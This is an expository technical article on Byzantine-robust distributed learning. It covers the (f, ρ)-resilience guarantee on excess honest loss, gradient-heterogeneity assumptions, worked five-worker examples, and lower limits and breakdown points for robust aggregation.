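# Resilience of Byzantine-robust aggregation: the (f, ρ) guarantee on excess loss over honest workers

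## Background: training a model when some workers may send anything

Byzantine-robust distributed learning means training one model on many machines when some of them may fail or cheat. Usually, a central server holds the model and n other machines, the workers, hold the data. Spreading the work makes larger models and datasets practical, and it lets a hospital or a phone owner contribute to a model without handing over the underlying records. But the server then relies on numbers it did not compute and cannot easily check. The word "Byzantine" comes from the Byzantine generals problem, which Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982 for computer systems whose parts may send false or contradictory messages. Under an (f, ρ) guarantee, with up to f Byzantine workers, the model's expected loss on the honest workers' data exceeds its lowest possible value by at most ρ.

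### One round of training

A model is a vector θ of d parameters. Each worker i has a loss function ℒᵢ(θ), the average error of the model on that worker's data. The gradient ∇ℒᵢ(θ) is the vector of the d partial derivatives of that loss. It points in the direction the loss rises fastest, so a small enough step in the opposite direction lowers the loss.

Training repeats one exchange. The server broadcasts the current model θₜ, every honest worker computes gᵢ = ∇ℒᵢ(θₜ) and sends it back, and the server merges the n vectors it receives with an aggregation rule F. Then it takes a step:

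θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − γ F(g₁, …, gₙ)

The learning rate γ sets the length of the step. In ordinary distributed training, F is the plain average. With large datasets, workers usually estimate the gradient from a random sample of their data, called a minibatch. This adds sampling noise to any real difference between workers.

The rounds are synchronous. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017) assume in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* that the server is reliable and treats a missing message as a vector of zeros, so a stalled machine is equivalent to a worker that sent a wrong gradient.

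### What a Byzantine worker may do

A Byzantine worker may send any vector in place of its gradient, and a different one each round. Blanchard and colleagues assume that it knows the whole system, including the aggregation rule F and the vectors the other workers send, and that Byzantine workers can coordinate. The definition has changed little since. *Tight Stability Bounds for Robust Distributed Learning* (Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) also allows collusion and access to everything that passes between the honest workers and the server. The attacker cannot alter the server's computation or an honest worker's message, and it controls at most f workers. If anyone may register as a worker, one person can register more than f times, and a proof that assumes at most f Byzantine workers then no longer applies.

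Few real failures behave like an all-knowing attacker, but assuming one is useful because a guarantee that holds against it also holds against a broken chip, and nobody has to work out in advance how the chip will break. Boudou and colleagues contrast Byzantine failures with data poisoning, a weaker attack in which a worker corrupts its data before training starts and then follows the algorithm. Unlike a Byzantine worker, a poisoned worker always sends a true gradient of some dataset.

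One current concern is silent data corruption, a hardware fault that produces a wrong result without raising an error. In *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025), Ma, Pei and colleagues obtained fifteen machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests for such faults, and trained identical language models on each of them and on a healthy machine. The gradient errors were mostly small. On the worst machine, the largest error in any step was about 5% of the length of the true gradient. But fine-tuning on some of the machines produced sudden spikes in the loss, a few of which ruined the model. Ma and colleagues also cite Meta's report that silent data corruption caused six interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, and Google's estimate that it occurred every week or two while Gemini was training.

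In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) calculate the effect of a fault that flips one exponent bit of a gradient entry in bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format. Flipping exponent bit j from zero to one multiplies the entry by 2 to the power 2ʲ. For the top bit (j = 7), that factor is 2¹²⁸, which turns an entry of 0.00001 into roughly 3 × 10³³. Averaging over a thousand workers still leaves an error of about 3 × 10³⁰.

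Deliberate attack becomes a serious possibility once strangers can join. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters that unvetted participants trained over the internet. A validator scored contributions partly by whether they lowered the loss on small batches of data, and the system rescaled each accepted contribution relative to the median length so that no single one could dominate. The run shows that people do train models in the setting the threat model describes. It is not evidence for an (f, ρ) guarantee, because its main defence relies on data that the validator can test contributions against. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (Ruan, Wang and Liu, 2026) places such score-based methods outside the theory for that reason, since the theory covers a server that has only the n vectors.

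### Why the plain average fails

Suppose worker n is Byzantine and wants the server to step along some vector v. It sends nv − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁), and the average becomes

(1/n) [g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁ + nv − (g₁ + … + gₙ₋₁)] = v

Suppose ten workers train a one-parameter model, and the nine honest workers each send a gradient of 1. The Byzantine worker can make the average −1 by sending −19, since (9 − 19)/10 = −1. The model then takes a step of the same size as it would with only honest gradients, but in the opposite direction.

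Blanchard and colleagues prove the same for every fixed weighted sum with non-zero weights, so weighting workers by dataset size does not help. Giving the attacker a weight of zero would help, but the server would have to know which worker to exclude. Hiding the honest gradients does not help much either. An attacker that cannot see them cannot make the average exactly v, but it can still send a vector large enough to dominate the average. A rule that tolerates even one Byzantine worker therefore cannot be a fixed weighted sum.

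### Which loss to minimise

When every worker is honest, the natural goal is to minimize the average loss over all n workers. No algorithm can guarantee this, even approximately, when some workers are Byzantine. To show why, Gupta and Vaidya (2020), in *Resilience in Collaborative Optimization*, assign every faulty worker a "true" loss, the one it would have used had it not failed, and compare two runs. In the first, all workers are honest and worker n has loss p. In the second, worker n is Byzantine and its true loss is q, but it behaves as if its loss were p. The server receives the same messages in both runs, so it returns the same model. Since q could be almost any function, that model may be far from the minimum of the average loss in the second run.

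The usual target is instead the honest loss, the average over the n − f honest workers:

ℒ(θ) = 1/(n − f) · Σ ℒᵢ(θ), summing over honest workers i

The excess loss of a model θ is ℒ(θ) − ℒ*, where ℒ* is the lowest value of ℒ. The server does not know which workers are faulty. There may be fewer than f of them, but *Approximate Byzantine Fault-Tolerance in Distributed Optimization* (Liu, Gupta and Vaidya, 2021) points out that the server cannot in general distinguish that case from exactly f. The paper therefore asks for a good answer on every set of n − f honest workers.

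### The shape of the honest loss

Even without an attacker, the speed at which gradient descent approaches ℒ* depends on the shape of ℒ. The theory describes that shape with two constants, L and μ. The loss is L-smooth if its gradient cannot change faster than L times the distance moved:

‖∇ℒ(θ′) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖ ≤ L ‖θ′ − θ‖

(‖·‖ is the ordinary length of a vector.) Smoothness keeps the loss below a parabola that touches it at the current point:

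ℒ(θ′) ≤ ℒ(θ) + ⟨∇ℒ(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (L/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

where ⟨·,·⟩ is the inner product. Put in one exact gradient step with learning rate 1/L, so that θ′ = θ − ∇ℒ(θ)/L, and the right-hand side comes to ℒ(θ) − ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖²/(2L). Every honest step therefore lowers the loss by at least that last term.

Strong convexity is the matching bound from below. The loss is μ-strongly convex if

ℒ(θ′) ≥ ℒ(θ) + ⟨∇ℒ(θ), θ′ − θ⟩ + (μ/2) ‖θ′ − θ‖²

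which makes it a bowl with a single lowest point and sides that curve up at least at rate μ. Many results need only a consequence of this, the Polyak-Łojasiewicz (PL) inequality:

‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≥ 2μ (ℒ(θ) − ℒ*)

PL means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its minimum. With two parameters, the loss θ₁²/2 satisfies PL with μ = 1 but is not strongly convex, because it is flat along θ₂ and so has a line of minimisers. The loss in least-squares regression often satisfies PL without being strongly convex, too.

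PL relates the size of the gradient to the excess loss. Combined with the drop per step from smoothness, it implies that each step along the exact gradient multiplies the excess loss by at most 1 − μ/L. If L is ten times μ, a hundred rounds reduce the excess to less than 0.003% of its initial value. With Byzantine workers, the steps no longer follow the exact gradient, and ρ comes from working out how much this weakens the reduction.

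Neural networks need not satisfy PL. For general smooth losses, *Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) bounds only ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖². A small gradient may mean that the model is good, or that it is in a flat region where the loss is still high. Deriving a ρ for a neural network's excess loss from such a bound therefore requires an argument that PL holds, or another condition that bounds excess loss in terms of the gradient.

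### How far honest gradients may differ

Even when the target is the honest loss, the server cannot distinguish a Byzantine worker from an honest one with unusual data, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026) observe in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*. Suppose three workers, at most one of them Byzantine, send messages that match the losses (θ − 1)²/2, (θ − 3)²/2 and (θ − 100)²/2. If the third worker is Byzantine, the honest loss is lowest at θ = 2, but if the first is, it is lowest at θ = 51.5. The messages are the same in both cases, so the server can rule out the second only with an assumption about how much honest workers may differ.

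The simplest such assumption, G-gradient dissimilarity, caps the variance of the honest gradients at every θ:

1/(n − f) · Σ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≤ G²

Two workers with losses θ²/2 and (θ − 2)²/2 satisfy this condition. Their gradients are θ and θ − 2, which average to θ − 1. Each gradient is at distance 1 from the average, so G = 1 works for every θ. The two losses have the same shape and differ only in where their minima lie.

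When the losses have different shapes, the assumption can fail even in ordinary problems. Allouah and colleagues give an example from least-squares regression with one parameter, θ, in which a data point (x₁, x₂) has the loss (θx₁ − x₂)²/2. There are two honest workers with one point each, and no attacker. Worker 1 holds (1, 0), so its loss is θ²/2 and its gradient is θ. Worker 2 holds (0, 1), so its loss is 1/2 for every θ and its gradient is 0. The average gradient is θ/2, both workers' gradients lie at distance |θ|/2 from it, and the variance is θ²/4. The variance is 25 at θ = 10 and 250,000 at θ = 1,000, and it grows without bound, so no finite G works for every θ.

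The squared length of the average gradient is also θ²/4, however, and this suggests a more forgiving assumption, (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity:

1/(n − f) · Σ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ) − ∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≤ G² + B² ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖²

The example satisfies it with G = 0 and B = 1. Honest workers' gradients may now differ widely far from the minimum, where the average gradient is large, provided they differ less as training approaches the minimum. Ruan and colleagues interpret G as the discrepancy between the workers' minimisers and the overall one, and B as the difference in scale between local and overall gradients, which fits both examples. Setting B = 0 recovers the simpler assumption.

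G also fails outside toy problems. Allouah and colleagues trained a least-squares model on a public dataset with seven honest workers, each holding one distinct data point, and three Byzantine workers that tried four published attacks. Training with a robust aggregation rule succeeded, although a theory that requires a finite G does not cover such a task.

Where do values for G and B come from? If the honest loss is L-smooth and satisfies PL with constant μ, and each honest worker's loss is convex and smooth with a constant of at most Lₘₐₓ, Allouah and colleagues prove that this pair is always valid:

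G² = 2/(n − f) · Σ ‖∇ℒᵢ(θ*)‖² and B² = 2Lₘₐₓ/μ − 1

where θ* minimises the honest loss. The value of G² is at most twice what it has to be, because the average gradient vanishes at θ* and G² alone must then cover the whole variance. The value of B² can be looser. In the two-worker regression Lₘₐₓ = 1 and μ = 1/2, so the formula gives B² = 3 where 1 is enough; a similar worst-case bound that Gaucher and colleagues quote, 2(L/μ − 1) with L now the smoothness of the workers' own losses, gives 2. The slack matters, since a larger B lowers the share of Byzantine workers for which anyone can prove anything.

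Toso, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression*, object to choosing G and B in advance and instead derive them for regression from a model of the data. In their linear case, G² reflects the squared distances between the workers' true parameters, plus sampling error, and B² is inversely proportional to the number of fresh samples each worker draws per round. This result depends on the assumption that every honest worker's inputs have the same covariance, which rules out differences in scale between workers. In the two-worker regression, x₁ is 1 for one worker and 0 for the other. This is an extreme violation of the assumption, and no amount of extra data of the same kind would bring B below 1.

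## Stating the guarantee: what f, ρ and the expectation each cover

Once a limit on heterogeneity is in place, the guarantee itself takes one line. A training algorithm that returns a model θ̂ is (f, ρ)-resilient if

𝔼[ℒ(θ̂) − ℒ*] ≤ ρ

for every set H of n − f honest workers and for anything the other f workers might send. Here ℒ is the honest loss computed over H, and 𝔼 averages over the algorithm's own random choices.

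Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) call this definition (f, ϱ)-robustness in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*, and Boudou and colleagues give it the name used here. In both papers, the displayed formula contains only the inequality. The words "for every" matter most in the proofs. For example, Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, derive a lower bound on the excess loss by running one algorithm twice with different honest workers and requiring it to meet the same upper bound both times.

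### An example with five workers

Suppose five workers train a one-parameter model. Four are honest, with losses ½(θ − a)² and targets a = 0, 1, 2 and 3, and the fifth is Byzantine. The average honest loss is lowest at the mean target, 1.5, and the excess loss of a model θ is ½(θ − 1.5)².

An honest worker's gradient is θ − a, where a is the worker's target, so a step with learning rate 1 moves the model to a. If the server uses the average or median of the five gradients instead, the step ends at the average or median of the reported targets. We can therefore treat the example as five reported numbers and a rule for combining them.

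If the Byzantine worker reports 100, the average of the five numbers is 21.2 and the excess loss is ½ × 19.7², or about 194. A report of 1,000 raises it to about 19,940. A large enough report pushes the excess loss above any finite ρ, so training with the plain average is not (1, ρ)-resilient for any ρ. The median of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 100 is 2. Whatever the Byzantine worker reports, the median stays between 1 and 2, so the excess loss never exceeds ½ × 0.5² = 0.125.

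The average does better than the median against some reports. If the Byzantine worker reports 2, the average is 1.6, with an excess of 0.005, while the median is 2, with an excess of 0.125. Ranking algorithms by their (f, ρ) guarantees compares their worst cases, not their performance against mild faults.

### Every honest set, within a class of losses

The excess loss of 0.125 holds only for these four honest targets, so it is not yet a valid ρ. If the worker that reported 0 is the Byzantine one instead, the honest average is 26.5, and the median, 2, has an excess loss of about 300.

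A limit on heterogeneity excludes that case. The honest workers' gradients have a variance of 1.25 when their targets are 0, 1, 2 and 3, and about 1,801 when their targets are 1, 2, 3 and 100. A guarantee for losses with G² = 1.25 covers the first set but not the second.

The median achieves ρ = G²/2 over all honest targets whose variance is at most G². If the median lies a distance D above the honest average, at least two of the four honest targets are at least D above that average, so the other two must average at least D below it. The variance is therefore at least D², which means D is at most G and the excess loss is at most G²/2. The same argument works if the median lies below the average. Honest targets of 0, 0, 2 and 2 reach this bound for G = 1. Their variance is 1, and a Byzantine report of 100 puts the median at 2, where the excess loss is 0.5.

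On this class of losses, one step with the median is therefore (1, G²/2)-resilient. When G² = 1.25, ρ is 0.625, five times the worst excess for the targets 0, 1, 2 and 3. In general, ρ depends on both the algorithm and the class of losses. *Robust Distributed Learning*, by Allouah and colleagues, specifies L-smooth, μ-strongly convex honest losses with (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity before it states any limit.

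The number f is also an upper bound, not a count of the workers that actually fail. Suppose the guarantee has f = 1 but all five workers are honest. Any four of them form an honest set, and the bound holds for each of the five such sets, provided each meets the assumptions. The average of the five sets' losses is the loss over all five workers, and the average of their minima is at most the minimum of that overall loss. The excess loss over all five workers is therefore also at most ρ, and the same argument works for any f.

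### Why the worst case stands outside the expectation

With every quantifier written out, the definition reads:

max over losses in the class, honest sets and attacks of 𝔼[ℒ(θ̂) − ℒ*] ≤ ρ

The expectation comes first, for one fixed attack, and the maximum comes afterwards. Both other ways of arranging them give a different guarantee.

Averaging over attacks as well could hide the one that matters, and nobody has a trustworthy probability distribution over attacks. Suppose the fifth worker reports a harmless 1.5 in 999 runs out of 1,000 and 100 in the remaining run. The plain average then has a mean excess loss of about 0.19, not far above the median's 0.125. But that figure depends on how often the fault occurs, and someone who wants to ruin the model can send 100 every time.

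The opposite change puts the maximum inside the expectation, so the attacker knows every random choice in advance. Suppose the server sorts the five reports and tosses a coin. On heads it returns the midpoint of the second and third smallest, and on tails the midpoint of the third and fourth. With honest targets 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a report of 100, heads gives 1.5 and an excess of zero, and tails gives 2.5 and an excess of 0.5. The expected excess is 0.25, and no other report raises it. An attacker who knew the result of the toss in advance could cause an excess of 0.5 every time by reporting 100 before tails and −100 before heads. Moving the maximum inside would therefore raise ρ for these targets from 0.25, its value under the standard definition, to 0.5.

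The attack fixed before taking the expectation is a strategy, so each of its messages may depend on everything that has happened so far. Farhadkhani and colleagues (2024) formalize this by building the expectation round by round, each time conditional on the history of models and messages, which excludes future samples. Their proof relies on this exclusion because it treats the honest workers' minibatch gradients as correct on average given the past. That step would fail if a Byzantine worker could choose a message to suit later minibatches.

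### What the expectation averages over

Minibatch sampling is the usual source of randomness, but there are others. In *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy By Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2022), the server returns a model drawn at random from all the training rounds, so the bound also averages over that draw. The theorem does not apply if a user keeps the last model instead.

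Some randomness comes from the defence itself. Bucketing, for example, shuffles the workers' vectors into random groups and averages each group before aggregation. Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) object in *Fixing by Mixing* that this randomness remains even when every worker sends an exact gradient. In their stochastic method, only the minibatches and the choice of final model are random. They therefore consider their expected bound strictly stronger than the one for bucketing, although the two bounds have much the same form.

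If the workers use all their data in every round and the server's rule is deterministic, no randomness remains to average over, so ρ bounds the excess loss of every run. In their 2024 paper, Farhadkhani and colleagues prove such a bound for an algorithm that uses full gradients, and a bound in expectation for one that uses sampled gradients.

### What an expected bound means for one run

Allouah and colleagues write that, under their (f, ϱ) definition, the server finds a model within ϱ of the minimum "in every execution". For a randomised algorithm, this is stronger than the inequality, which bounds only the expected excess. The coin-tossing server has an expected excess of at most 0.25 on the four targets, but when it receives a report of 100, half of its runs end with an excess of 0.5.

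What does follow for a single run comes from Markov's inequality. Excess loss is never negative, so for any threshold c > 0

P(ℒ(θ̂) − ℒ* ≥ c) ≤ ρ/c

whatever the attack. The reason is simple: if more than a fraction ρ/c of runs had an excess of c or more, those runs alone would push the average above ρ. With ρ = 0.01, at most one run in ten can have an excess of 0.1 or more, and at most one in a hundred can reach 1. For thresholds at or below ρ the inequality is empty.

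This bound cannot be improved without further information. For the coin-tossing server, ρ = 0.25 and c = 0.5 give a limit of one half, and exactly half the runs have an excess of at least 0.5. Guaranteeing an excess below 0.1 in 99% of runs from a bound on the expected excess alone requires ρ ≤ 0.001. If someone trains a hundred models with ρ = 0.01, the excess losses sum to at most 1 on average, but a single bad model could account for nearly all of that total.

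A guarantee can instead state its failure probability. *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks* (2022) uses such a definition, where the bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ once the honest workers have enough data. These guarantees are easy to combine. For example, two with δ = 1/3 hold together with probability at least 1/3. The formal definition in *Fixing by Mixing* is stricter and has no expectation. Allouah and colleagues concede that their own stochastic theorem may not satisfy it, and they urge later work to aim for bounds that hold with probability one.

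### Other versions of the definition

Some papers define "resilience" by a quantity other than excess loss. Liu and colleagues bound the distance from the model to the nearest minimiser of the honest loss, and they consider only deterministic algorithms. They object to loss-based measures because these change when the losses are rescaled. In the example, the median is never more than 0.5 from the honest minimiser. Multiplying every loss by ten leaves this maximum distance unchanged but raises the worst excess loss from 0.125 to 1.25.

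Bounding the distance to the minimizer instead of the excess loss makes sense when people want the parameter itself, such as a meeting point for a group of robots. The case for it is weaker for a predictive model, because distance depends on the units of the parameters and can be large where the loss is nearly flat. With a loss of θ²/2000, for example, a model ten units from the minimum has an excess loss of only 0.05. If the loss is L-smooth, a distance of at most ε implies an excess loss of at most Lε²/2. If the loss is μ-strongly convex, an excess loss of at most ρ implies a distance of at most √(2ρ/μ).

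For neural networks, the guarantee usually bounds the squared norm of the honest gradient instead of the excess loss, because no practical method is guaranteed to find the global minimum of a general non-convex loss. Smoothness alone implies ‖∇ℒ(θ)‖² ≤ 2L(ℒ(θ) − ℒ*), so a small excess loss implies a small gradient. The converse holds under the PL inequality, where a squared gradient norm of at most ε gives ρ = ε/(2μ).

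Boudou and colleagues define two versions of resilience, which measure the loss on different data. Empirical resilience uses the honest workers' training data, and statistical resilience uses fresh data from the same sources. If the honest targets average 1.5 in the training data but 1.6 at the source, a model at 1.5 has an empirical excess of zero and a statistical excess of 0.005. Both definitions average over the algorithm's randomness, but the result the paper uses to pass from training data to fresh data also averages over the draw of the training data. That result therefore describes a typical training set, and a particular group of workers may have an unrepresentative one.

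| Work | Name | What the bound limits | Averages over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | (f, ε)-resilience | Distance to the nearest minimiser | Nothing |
| Allouah and colleagues, *Robust Distributed Learning* | (f, ε)-resilience | Excess loss | Nothing |
| Allouah and colleagues, *Fixing by Mixing* | (f, ε)-Byzantine resilience | Squared gradient | Nothing |
| Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022 | (f, ε)-resilience | Squared gradient of a loss that all honest workers share | The algorithm's randomness |
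| Allouah and colleagues, *Trilemma* | (f, ϱ)-robustness | Excess loss on training data | The algorithm's randomness |
| Boudou and colleagues | (f, ρ)-resilience, empirical or statistical | Excess loss on training or fresh data | The algorithm's randomness |

### Similar names for aggregation rules

Much of this vocabulary also describes aggregation rules. The 2022 paper by Farhadkhani and colleagues defines (f, ε)-resilience for algorithms and (f, λ)-resilient averaging for rules, which limits the distance between a rule's output and the honest average to λ times the largest distance between two honest vectors. *A Survey on Fault-tolerance in Distributed Optimization and Machine Learning* (Liu, 2021) lists (f, ε)-resilience next to (α, f)-resilience, a criterion for rules that uses α for an angle. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning* (Yi, You and colleagues,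 2023) sets out four criteria for rules, including (f, κ)-robustness. *Byzantine-Resilient SGD in High Dimensions on Heterogeneous Data* (2020) uses "resilience" for a property of a set of points, meaning that dropping a small fraction of them barely moves their average.

The units usually show which kind of claim a paper is making. The coefficients κ and λ are pure numbers, because multiplying every vector by ten scales both sides of their defining inequalities by the same factor. In contrast, ρ is an amount of loss.

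A sentence such as "the median is (f, ρ)-resilient" is therefore shorthand for a claim about a training algorithm that uses the median, since the median itself only combines vectors and has no excess loss. In the five-worker example, if the model starts at θ = 100, the learning rate is 0.1 instead of 1, and the Byzantine worker keeps the median target at 2, the excess loss is about 3,900 after one round and about 0.126 after a hundred. The rule, the workers and the attack are the same in both cases, so a value of ρ has to come with a number of rounds, a learning rate and some limit on how bad the starting model is.

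### What a complete claim must name

- The number of workers n, the ceiling f, and what the faulty workers can do. A bound proved for data poisoning need not hold for Byzantine workers.
- The class of honest losses: the smoothness constant L, the constant μ if the proof uses PL or strong convexity, the heterogeneity constants G and B, and the noise bound σ² if workers sample minibatches.
- The whole algorithm, including what honest workers send, the aggregation rule, the learning rates, the number of rounds, the starting point and which model the server returns.
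- The quantity that the bound limits, and whether it refers to training data or to fresh data.
- Every source of randomness inside the expectation, or a failure probability if the bound has one.
- The value of ρ with its constants. Farhadkhani and colleagues summarise the lasting part of their 2024 bound as being of order (f/n) · G²/μ. With ten workers and f = 1, the explicit formula in their theorem gives about 3.8 G²/μ, which is 38 times as large as 0.1 G²/μ.

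A complete claim for the median in the example would read as follows. At most one of five workers is Byzantine and may send anything. The honest workers have losses ½(θ − a)² and send exact gradients with variance at most G². From any starting point, one step along the median gradient with learning rate 1 gives a model whose excess honest loss on the training data is at most G²/2 in every run.

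## Checking that the target is attainable: lower limits on ρ

Some values of ρ are too small for any algorithm to achieve, however long it trains. Anyone stating or judging a guarantee can therefore start by comparing its ρ with the known lower limits, which all follow from the same argument.

### One output for two honest sets

An attacker and an honest worker with unusual data can send the same messages. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) shows that this ambiguity puts a lower limit on the error of every algorithm.

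We can derive such a limit by assigning a loss to each of the n workers and picking two different sets of n − f workers. In the first scenario, the first set is honest, and the other f workers are Byzantine but still send the gradients of their assigned losses. In the second scenario, the second set is honest and the remaining f workers do the same. The server receives identical messages in every round of both scenarios, so it returns the same model, or the same distribution of models if it makes random choices. This output must meet the guarantee for both honest losses.

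Suppose both honest losses are quadratic with curvature c, and their minima are a distance D apart. A model at distance r from one minimum and s from the other has excess losses of cr²/2 and cs²/2. Since r + s is at least D, the average of the two is at least cD²/8, so one of them is at least that large. The midpoint has an excess loss of exactly cD²/8 in both scenarios. A randomized algorithm cannot do better, because the average is at least cD²/8 for every model it might return, and therefore also in expectation.

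More computation does not help either, because even exact knowledge of all n loss functions would not identify which set is honest. The Byzantine workers only send correct gradients of a false loss, so the same limits apply to data poisoning whenever some dataset produces that loss.

### Why half the workers is too many

Liu and colleagues use two workers, one of them possibly Byzantine, to show that no finite ρ can be guaranteed when f is at least n/2. Let the workers' losses be θ²/2 and (θ − D)²/2. If only worker 1 is honest, the minimum is at 0, and if only worker 2 is honest, it is at D. Every output has an excess loss of at least D²/8 in one of these two cases. This bound grows without limit as D increases (it is 1,250 for D = 100 and 125,000 for D = 1,000), so no finite ρ holds for every D.

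The same happens with more workers. If f = n/2, half of the workers have the first loss and the other half have the second. If f is larger, two groups of n − f workers replace the two halves, and the remaining workers are Byzantine in both scenarios.

No limit on heterogeneity makes the guarantee attainable here, because all the honest workers in each scenario have the same loss and so already meet the strictest limit, G = 0 and B = 0. When f is below n/2, however, any two sets of n − f workers share at least n − 2f members. A heterogeneity limit then keeps each honest set close to the shared workers, and so keeps the two minima close to each other. If G and B are both zero, the server can follow the gradient that more than half the workers send.

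### The smallest case in full

Suppose five workers, at most one of them Byzantine, have losses ½(θ − a)² and report targets a of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1. If the worker that reported 1 is Byzantine, the honest mean is 0. If one of the others is Byzantine, the honest targets are 0, 0, 0 and 1, and their mean is 1/4. The best single output is 1/8, halfway between the two means, and its excess loss is ½ × (1/8)² = 1/128 in both cases.

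The workers' gradients are identical in the first case. In the second, three gradients lie 1/4 from their average and one lies 3/4 from it, so the variance is (3 × 1/16 + 9/16)/4 = 3/16. Both cases therefore belong to the class with G² = 3/16, and no algorithm can guarantee a ρ below 1/128 on that class.

The calculation works for any n and any f below n/2. Let every loss have curvature μ, and let f workers report a target a while the rest report 0. In the second scenario, a share p = f/(n − f) of the honest workers has target a. The honest mean is then pa, and the variance of the gradients is μ²p(1 − p)a². Setting this variance equal to G² gives

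D² = p²a² = (G²/μ²) · p/(1 − p) = (G²/μ²) · f/(n − 2f)

and the limit μD²/8 becomes

ρ ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − 2f) · G²

With n = 5, f = 1, μ = 1 and G² = 3/16, the right-hand side is 1/8 × 1/3 × 3/16 = 1/128, as before.

Karimireddy and colleagues had proved a limit of order (f/n) · G²/μ. The factor f/n is close to f/(n − 2f) when few workers are Byzantine, but much smaller when nearly half are. With 100 workers, the two factors are 0.1 and 0.125 at f = 10, and 0.49 and 24.5 at f = 49.

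### A stronger limit from a symmetric attack

An attacker can force a larger excess loss. Suppose the five reports are −1, 0, 0, 0 and 1. The honest mean is −1/4 if the worker that reported 1 is Byzantine, and 1/4 if the worker that reported −1 is. The honest variance is 3/16 in both cases, as before, but the means are now twice as far apart. The best output is 0, which has an excess loss of 1/32 in either case, four times the earlier limit.

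Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, use the three-worker version, with reports −a, 0 and a, to show that a server cannot recover the average of the honest workers' regression slopes even when every honest worker reports its slope without error. With f workers on each side, the same arrangement raises the general limit to

ρ ≥ (1/2μ) · f/(n − 2f) · G²

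For five workers with f = 1 and μ = 1, this lower limit is G²/6. One step with the median guarantees G²/2 on the same class, so no algorithm can improve on the median's guarantee by more than a factor of three.

Liu and colleagues apply the symmetric attack to arbitrary losses, with no bound on the gradients. Suppose that dropping at most f of the n − f honest workers moves the minimum by more than ε. Byzantine workers can then present losses that move it equally far in the opposite direction, so every output lies more than ε from one of the two possible minima. A deterministic algorithm can therefore guarantee an output within ε of the honest workers' minimum only if dropping up to f of them never moves that minimum by more than ε.

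They also prove a partial converse, that a distance of 2ε is achievable under that condition. Their algorithm collects every worker's entire loss function and examines every subset of n − f workers. For 100 workers and f = 10, there are about 17 trillion such subsets, so the algorithm shows what is possible in principle but is not a practical way to train.

### When honest losses differ in shape

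So far all the losses have had the same curvature, which is why B played no part. Allouah and colleagues extend the limit to (G, B)-gradient dissimilarity in *Robust Distributed Learning*. Suppose that f is between 0 and n/2, that the honest loss is L-smooth and μ-strongly convex with μ < L, and that G > 0. An algorithm can then be (f, ρ)-resilient only if

f/n < 1/(2 + B²) and ρ ≥ (1/8μ) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f) · G²

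Setting B = 0 recovers the formula from the five-worker example. With n = 5 and f = 1, the lower limit is G²/(24μ) for B² = 0, G²/(16μ) for B² = 1 and G²/(8μ) for B² = 2. At B² = 3 the denominator reaches zero, and no finite ρ is possible.

The proof divides the workers into three groups with quadratic losses:

| Number of workers | Loss | Honest in |
|---|---|---|
| f | (α/2)‖θ − z‖² | First scenario |
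| n − 2f | (β/2)‖θ‖² | Both |
| f | (α/2)‖θ‖² | Second scenario |

In the second scenario, the honest loss has its minimum at 0. In the first, the f workers with target z shift the minimum towards z, and the shared workers limit this shift to a degree that depends on β. The proof makes the distance between the two minima as large as the heterogeneity limit permits.

B controls how different α and β may be. Far from the minimum, z hardly matters, and the honest gradients are roughly αθ and βθ. With p = f/(n − f) as before, the heterogeneity limit then requires

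p(1 − p)(α − β)² ≤ B² (pα + (1 − p)β)²

If B = 0, α and β must be equal, as in the five-worker example. A larger B lets the shared workers' losses be flatter, so that they hold the minimum back less. They can be completely flat (β = 0) when 1 − p ≤ B²p, which is equivalent to f/n ≥ 1/(2 + B²).

G limits how far apart the minima can be. The average gradient is zero at the minimum θ₁ of the first honest loss, so the variance there can be at most G². This variance is β²‖θ₁‖² · (n − 2f)/f. The flatter the shared losses, the farther θ₁ can lie from 0 before the variance exceeds G².

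Below the threshold, β cannot be zero. Allouah and colleagues choose α = μ(1 + B²) and β = μ(1 − B²f/(n − 2f)), which makes the curvature of both honest losses exactly μ. The heterogeneity limit must hold at every θ and not only at the minimum, and they check that it does when

‖θ₁‖² = (G²/μ²) · f/(n − (2 + B²)f)

Putting this into μD²/8 gives the theorem.

The symmetric attack works here too. If the third group's target is −z instead of 0, the second scenario becomes a mirror image of the first and satisfies the same assumptions. The distance between the minima doubles, and the constant 1/8 in the theorem rises to 1/2. This limit equals the long-run error that Allouah and colleagues prove for gradient descent with an ideal aggregation rule.

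### The breakdown point

The fraction 1/(2 + B²) is the breakdown point. An example with three workers, at most one of them Byzantine, shows why a guarantee fails there. Their losses are (θ − z)², a constant, and θ². The constant loss is the β = 0 case, which can arise in practice, as it did for the second worker in the earlier two-worker regression.

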